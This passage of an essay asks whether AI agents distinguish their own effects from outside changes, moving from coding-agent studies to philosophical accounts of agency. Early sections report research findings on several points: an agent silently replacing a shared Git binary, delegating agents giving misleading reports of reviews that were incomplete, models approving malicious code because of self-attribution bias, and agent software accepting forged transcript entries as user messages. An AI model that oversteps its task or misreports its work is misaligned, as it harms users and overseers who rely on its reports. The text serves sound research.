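Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Touch*, found that users had changed the code in 59.0% of the real sessions they analysed. The researchers then inserted small edits that conflicted with the task while nine coding models were working. The share of tasks solved fell by an average of 7.7 percentage points, with a drop of 1.3 points for GPT 5.5 and 16.5 for Qwen3-Coder-480B. In 63.3% of the failed runs, the conflicting code was still there at the end. However, the agents received a message attributing each edit to the user, so they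 never had to work out who had made it. They might have kept the code because they missed the conflict or because they deferred to the user.

Some agent software detects outside changes for the model. *Orchestral AI* (2026) describes a tool that stores a hash of each file, a short code computed from its contents, when the agent reads it. If the hash has changed when the agent tries to edit the file, the tool prompts the model to read it again. The check shows that the file changed but not who changed it, so the warning would presumably be the same if the agent had altered the file with a script and forgotten.

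Agents can protect other people's work without recognizing that it isn't their own. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) reports that agents kept another party's simultaneous edit in all 99 valid runs with real models, either by rereading the file or by adding to the end of it, and both methods work regardless of who made the edit.

The same study found that three widely used coding agents load their saved notes into the next session as instructions, so an agent's own output comes back looking like outside input. When a session resumed, all three programs also accepted a forged entry in the saved transcript and passed it to the model as a user message. They checked the entry's format but not its source.

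Agents have more trouble telling what they caused when several of them share a computer. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes one agent that replaced the shared copy of Git, a program that tracks changes to code. Later tests ran the altered version, and nothing in the task indicated the change. An agent that blamed its own code for an unexpected test result could spend a long time fixing the wrong thing. Agents that delegate may also report work they never saw. When Smyth and colleagues required agents to use helpers, more reviews covered every file, but 83% to 100% of the incomplete reviews were still misleading, depending on the model.

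### Judging one's own work

Models can treat their own actions differently even when nobody asks who took them. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the quality or risk of actions such as code changes. They showed the same action either in the user's message in a new conversation or in an earlier assistant turn. Models tended to rate the action as safer or more correct when it was in the assistant's turn. In one setting, this placement made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions hidden in a project's files.

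The role label doesn't fully explain this bias. In a new conversation, GPT-5's ratings separated its own working code from its failing code with a near-perfect score of 0.99. The score fell to 0.92 when the code was in an earlier assistant turn. But when Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code in that position, its ratings scored 0.99. Across pairs of models, the bias was usually strongest when a model rated its own code.

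Something about a model's own text therefore seems to matter as well as its position. It could be the text's style or its predictability, but the experiments don't distinguish between them. Simply telling a model that it had written the code usually changed its average rating by less than half a point out of ten, a weaker effect than author labels had in some tests of AI graders. The bias also varied between tasks, and in some tasks it appeared even with actions the model hadn't produced.

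These results show that authorship can influence a model's judgment, but they do not show that the model can identify which actions were its own. Similarly, a person can be lenient towards their own essay without recognising that they wrote it.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies tests whether an agent can distinguish between identical changes that have different causes. Zhang and colleagues come close, since their category of unexpected results includes technical glitches and human interference, but they score whether the agent notices the actual state, not whether it identifies the cause.

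A direct test could use one line in a settings file. The agent tries to change the line, and a second program sometimes makes exactly the same change. The experimenter secretly controls whether the agent's command works, and the command returns the same message either way. There are four useful combinations:

| Agent's command | Second program | Line at the end | Who changed it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
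| Works | Does nothing | Changed | The agent |
| Fails silently | Makes the change | Changed | The second program |
| Never sent | Makes the change | Changed | The second program |
| Fails silently | Does nothing | Unchanged | Nobody |

An agent that relies only on its record of commands would say it made the change in the first, second and fourth cases. One that also checks the file would get the fourth right but still get the second wrong, as a person might after flipping a dead light switch just as a timer turned on the light. To get all four right, the agent needs evidence of the cause, such as a system log that shows which program made each edit. The experimenter has to provide that evidence in every case, because without it the first two cases would look identical to the agent, and the only correct answer would be that it can't tell.

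The score should be how much more often the agent claims the change in the first case than in the second.

The experimenter could also test whether the agent uses the distinction by asking it to undo only its own changes. An agent that could tell the cases apart would restore the line in the first case and leave it alone in the second. Comparing this behaviour with the agent's answers would show whether it acts on information that it doesn't report. Removing the log in some runs would show whether the agent had been using the log or guessing from the command it sent.

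## When such a distinction counts towards agency

An agent that got all four cases in that test right would be telling its own effects apart from those of another program. A speakerphone's echo canceller does something similar, and few people would call it an agent.

When a caller's voice comes out of the loudspeaker, some of the sound bounces off the walls and into the microphone. Without an echo canceller, callers would hear themselves a moment later. The canceller receives a copy of the signal that goes to the loudspeaker, predicts the echo and subtracts the prediction from what the microphone picks up. Suppose, for simplicity, that the echo is a fixed fraction h of the loudspeaker signal x, and that someone in the room produces speech s. The microphone picks up

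y = hx + s.

If the canceller's estimate of the fraction is w, it sends the caller

e = y − wx = s + (h − w)x.

With x = 10, h = 0.3 and s = 2, the microphone picks up 5. A canceller with w = 0.3 subtracts 3 and sends on 2, which is exactly the speech. This is the same subtraction as the electric fish's, written with different symbols.

The canceller also learns. If someone moves the phone and h rises to 0.4, a common rule corrects the estimate:

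w ← w + μex,

where μ sets the speed of learning. If nobody in the room is talking and μ is 0.005, the leftover echo is 4 − 3 = 1, so w rises from 0.3 to 0.35, then to 0.375, and so on towards 0.4. Real cancellers have many such fractions, each for a different delay, much like the fish's granule cells. They also slow or stop learning while someone in the room is talking, because the speech would push w away from its correct value.

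The canceller therefore has a copy of an outgoing signal, a forward model that improves with practice, and a comparator, so if it isn't an agent, it must lack something else.

### Four candidate conditions

Writers on agency have suggested several conditions that bear on whether a source marker counts towards it:

- The marker comes from the system's own control process, not from a label or signal that someone else supplies.
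- It covers effects in the world, not only the system's outputs.
- It guides later action and learning.
- It serves goals that the system has.

The canceller doesn't meet the condition about control, because the caller determines what comes out of the loudspeaker. It would work just as well on a radio in the room if someone connected it to the radio's signal. In the cricket, by contrast, the inhibiting signal comes from the circuit that drives the wings.

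In 1998 the philosopher Susan Hurley defended a version of the condition about effects. She argued that having a perspective on the world requires a two-way dependence between what a creature perceives and what it does, and that the creature must keep track of how its actions change what it perceives. A role label doesn't track such changes, because it marks text as the model's without recording the text's effects. The canceller does better, since its estimate w describes how the room changes the sound.

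The philosopher Fred Dretske argues that an output is an action only if the system produces it because it is sensitive to the benefit of doing so, and that a system shows this sensitivity by learning. That excludes a thermostat, whose designers chose its responses, and a plant, whose responses evolved. The canceller does learn, but only to subtract better, and nothing it learns changes what the loudspeaker plays.

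Goals are the most contested condition. Pezzulo and colleagues point out that living things have needs from the outset. An animal's brain predicts what its body will need and judges outcomes by whether they help meet those needs, whereas engineers usually give an AI system its goals from outside. Whether such a goal can be the system's own depends on what it takes to have a goal, and the two most developed accounts disagree about that.

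### Goals that come from self-maintenance

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) start from the idea, shared by most definitions, that an agent does something by itself according to some goal or norm. They derive three requirements from it: an agent must maintain itself as an individual distinct from its surroundings, be the active source of its interaction with them, and regulate that interaction by norms of its own.

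Their examples show why they require all three conditions. A kitten warmed by its mother is an individual and benefits from the warmth, but the mother is the source of the interaction. A person with a Parkinson's tremor is the source of the movement, but the tremor follows no norm. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three. It rebuilds itself from what it absorbs, it drives its own swimming, and some chemicals are good or bad for it because of how it is made.

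Being the source of an interaction is harder to define than it looks. Energy can't be the criterion, because a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. Statistics don't help much either, since someone who dives off a cliff falls in nearly the same way as someone who slips. Barandiaran and colleagues settle on control over the conditions of the interaction. In their equations, the agent's state S and the environment's state E influence each other, but an extra equation,

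Δp = H(S),

lets the agent alter p, a condition that governs how they do so. The diver's jump exchanges solid ground for free fall, after which gravity does the rest.

The echo canceller falls well short of agency. Engineers decided where it begins and ends, and it would last just as long if it let every echo through, so an echo is a failure only for the caller. Barandiaran and colleagues make a similar point about robots, which people often call agents only because their parts are bolted together and the whole does something useful for an observer.

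The cricket is a difficult case for this account, though, because a male's song uses energy, can attract predators, and helps him reproduce rather than stay alive. Barandiaran and colleagues can reply that they don't tie norms to metabolism, since habits and social practices can also sustain themselves and so create norms. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, give the example of a philosopher who struggles to write well because doing so maintains her identity as a philosopher. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, likewise notes that the three requirements don't mention being alive, and argues that they can apply to groups and to combinations of people and machines, which definitions based on intentions cannot show to be autonomous agents.

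This reply makes the account more plausible but less strict. If a network of habits can ground goals, a trained system might qualify too, provided its activity sustained it and it could fall apart without that activity. Current reinforcement-learning agents don't seem to meet that condition, since the program stays on the disk however badly it plays.

### Acting differently when actions have different effects

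*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent. The definition doesn't depend on where a system's goal came from.

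Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. If it goes right, its chance of finding the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it goes left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose the ice changes so that the mouse slides to the opposite side 75% of the time. The two chances swap, and a mouse that has had time to learn this will go left. That change of policy is the evidence of agency. A single unannounced change would prove nothing, because the mouse couldn't have adapted to it.

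The same method can separate goals from means. The mouse's policy depends on the ice only because the mouse's position affects whether it gets the cheese. If position no longer affected that, the policy would stop depending on the ice. But the policy depends on the rule for getting cheese even when the experimenter blocks any further effects of getting the cheese. Kenton and colleagues take this as the sign of a goal.

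A thermostat fails the test because it would keep switching the heater on in the cold even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning the same way. They count the training process as an agent, but usually not the finished policy, because it can no longer adapt.

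The echo canceller gets a mixed result. If its subtraction counts as its action and an engineer halves the effect of that subtraction, the learning rule will double w, from 0.4 to 0.8, and the echo will disappear again. But if the engineer reverses the effect, so that the canceller adds its estimate instead of subtracting it, the same rule will make w grow and the echo get louder, whereas the mouse can cope with a reversal. So an adaptive canceller has a little of what Kenton and colleagues look for, while a thermostat has none. It seems more natural to accept that this kind of agency comes in degrees, though anyone who finds this conclusion absurd could instead require adaptation to a wider range of changes.

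The result also depends on where the observer draws the boundary of the system. Some reinforcement-learning programs have an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates their value. Under Kenton and colleagues' method, such a program counts as two agents when its parts are modelled separately and as one when it is modelled at a coarser level. Barandiaran and colleagues would object that an agent should draw its own boundary. If an observer has to draw it, something else has to explain what makes the observer a single agent, and so on without end.

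### The conditions applied to three systems

| Condition | Echo canceller | Singing cricket | Reinforcement-learning agent in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The marker comes from its own control process | No, the caller supplies the signal | Yes, from the song circuit | Yes, though a designer specifies the action channel |
| It covers effects in the world | Yes, the echo in the room | Barely, since it carries only the timing of the song | Yes, if the agent learns what its actions change |
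| It guides later action and learning | It improves only the subtraction | It protects hearing between chirps, with no sign of learning | Yes, when the agent plans with it |
| It serves the system's goals | No, except in a very weak sense | Yes | Yes for Kenton and colleagues, no for Barandiaran and colleagues |

The cricket's marker is cruder than the canceller's, and a gate like it would be useless in a conversation. But the cricket is the clearer case of an agent, so its agency can't come from how well it separates its own sounds from others. It differs from the canceller because its marker originates in its own singing and helps an animal that has something at stake.

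The entries for the reinforcement-learning agent assume that it has a marker, but many such agents only learn which action earns the most reward in each situation and never represent what they changed. An agent like the one that used AC-State's output to plan its maze routes is a better candidate. Its reliance on a designer's label seems a weak reason to deny that its actions were its own, since an animal relies on its wiring in much the same way.

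### Whether a language model has actions of its own

A language model may seem not to qualify as an agent even before any of these conditions apply. On one influential view, which G. and Lindsey trace to the writer Janus and the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, a pretrained model is a simulator. It can continue a text as any of the characters in its training data would, but it has no identity of its own. Post-training makes one character, the Assistant, the default. On this view, when the model writes "I deleted the file", the speaker is the Assistant and the network has not acted, just as a novelist does not commit a character's crime.

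The comparison with a novelist fails once the model has tools, because a file it deletes is really gone. Kenton and colleagues' test could then apply whichever character the model is playing. Suppose an experimenter tells an agent that the commands for saving and deleting have swapped effects. If the agent swaps the commands, the combination of model, prompt and software has adapted its behaviour to the new effects, even though nobody has retrained the network. A defender of the role-play view can accept this and still say that the goal belongs to the character. If a new instruction can turn a careful assistant into a saboteur, it is hard to attribute the goal of keeping the file to the network itself.

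G. and Lindsey argue that post-training weakens the simulator view because it usually trains the model to produce only the Assistant's words, and often rewards those words for achieving something rather than for resembling existing text. They suggest that the model may shift from simulating the Assistant to what they call enaction, where it treats the Assistant's words as its own actions and its internal states as what determines those words. Their evidence is the lower entropy on a model's own text and the early choice of a topic. They also had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write text in each of eight personas and then process each text in all eight. Entropy was lower when the writing and processing personas matched, and lowest when both were the default Assistant.

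If the model played every character with equal detachment, the Assistant shouldn't stand out. But it could also stand out because the model has had more practice at that role, and G. and Lindsey name familiarity from training as a likely contributor. The results are therefore better evidence that the model favours one role than that it has stopped playing roles. The models tested were also well behind the best of their time, and the prompts were simple. The experiments don't show what happens when a model's own words alternate with tool results and documents, which is where the difference between acting and reading would matter most.

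Barandiaran and Almendros have other reasons for denying that language models are agents. A model doesn't produce or maintain itself, its goals come from a training objective outside it, and it mostly reacts to prompts. They concede that feeding a model's outputs back into its input makes it more of a source of its own behaviour, especially when software adds memory and tools. They also accept that a language model easily counts as an agent for philosophers who define the mind by how it processes information. On that view, a system that infers from a forecast that somebody should take an umbrella achieves the same thing whether or not it has a hand to pick the umbrella up.

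Some of their argument has become less convincing. They write that a model has no internal state and doesn't recognise its mistakes unless prompted. But the key-value cache carries information beyond the words themselves from one step to the next, and reasoning models often correct themselves. The objection about self-maintenance is unaffected, because better reasoning would not make a model's existence depend on what it writes.

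### Agency without a model of oneself

A more basic challenge is that an agent may not need to tell its own effects from outside events at all. The bacterium is Barandiaran and colleagues' clearest example of an agent, yet they point out that it has no access to its own movement through space. It senses a chemical concentration that rises and falls. If the concentration goes up, the bacterium presumably responds in the same way whether it swam towards the food or the food drifted towards it.

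This works because the bacterium only needs to keep going when conditions improve, whatever the cause. Telling its own effects apart from external events becomes valuable to a system when the right response depends on the cause. For example, an animal that fled whenever its own wings stirred the air would do badly, as would a robot that kept repairing damage it was causing. The ability to make this distinction is therefore better evidence of how sophisticated an agent is than of whether a system is an agent.

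Even simple nervous systems may contain more of a self-model than the bacterium does. Pezzulo and colleagues describe recordings from 109 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* while a device held it still. Its neural activity nevertheless went through distinct patterns for going forward, reversing and turning. They take this to be a minimal model of the movements the worm can make, with little about the outside world. But to know that it has just moved, the worm would also need a signal linking the pattern to an actual movement.

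### An indicator of consciousness

The best-known proposal that mentions a system's model of its own effects is about consciousness, not agency. In 2023, Butlin, Long and colleagues listed properties that scientific theories associate with consciousness, to help assess AI systems. *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* (2024) reproduces the list, which includes agency and embodiment as separate properties. Agency means learning from feedback and choosing outputs to pursue goals, especially when goals compete. Embodiment means modelling how outputs affect inputs, including some systematic effects, and using that model in perception or control. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) keeps both with almost the same wording, but calls the first "minimal agency".

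The reference to systematic effects is meant to separate embodied systems from other planners. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, could predict what might follow from a move and plan accordingly. But the next position it received also depended on its opponent, whereas when an animal turns its head, the image shifts in a direct and regular way.

Two philosophical ideas connect embodiment to consciousness. Hurley held that a conscious subject needs a single point of view, and keeping track of one's own movements helps to provide it. According to the sensorimotor theory of perception, seeing partly consists of using practical knowledge of how the view would change if one moved. Someone who rejects both ideas has much less reason to treat embodiment as a sign of consciousness.

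Read literally, the wording about embodiment might include the echo canceller. If the loudspeaker signal counts as its output, the canceller models how that output affects its input and uses the model to clean up what it receives. Satisfying this one property therefore shows very little, though that isn't a serious problem for a list in which each property is only partial evidence. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) sets a higher standard, requiring evidence that a system has learned how its actions change its sensory input, anticipates those changes, is surprised when they don't occur, and perceives things in terms of how they behave when it interacts with them. The canceller arguably meets the earlier criteria in a crude way, but not the last. Another criterion in the framework is whether a system perceives its surroundings as possibilities for action, which a canceller plainly doesn't.

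*Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* argues that even if an AI had every property on the 2023 list, people should still be agnostic about whether it is conscious. *Agency in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) separates the functional side of agency, which researchers can monitor, from its phenomenal side, or what it is like to act. A system could do well on the functional side and have no experience of acting.

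Desmurget's experiments with brain stimulation showed that people can act without feeling that they acted, and can feel that they acted when they did not. A system may therefore have agency without experiencing it, and a report of the experience does not establish that anything acted.

Language models are harder to assess because they learned the words for feeling in control from people, so they could describe that feeling convincingly without having it. Shanahan also argues in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) that words for consciousness are ordinarily used among creatures who share a world, and that applying them to a disembodied system departs too far from that use. A critic may think this argument gives too much weight to how people learned the words, but the first difficulty would remain.
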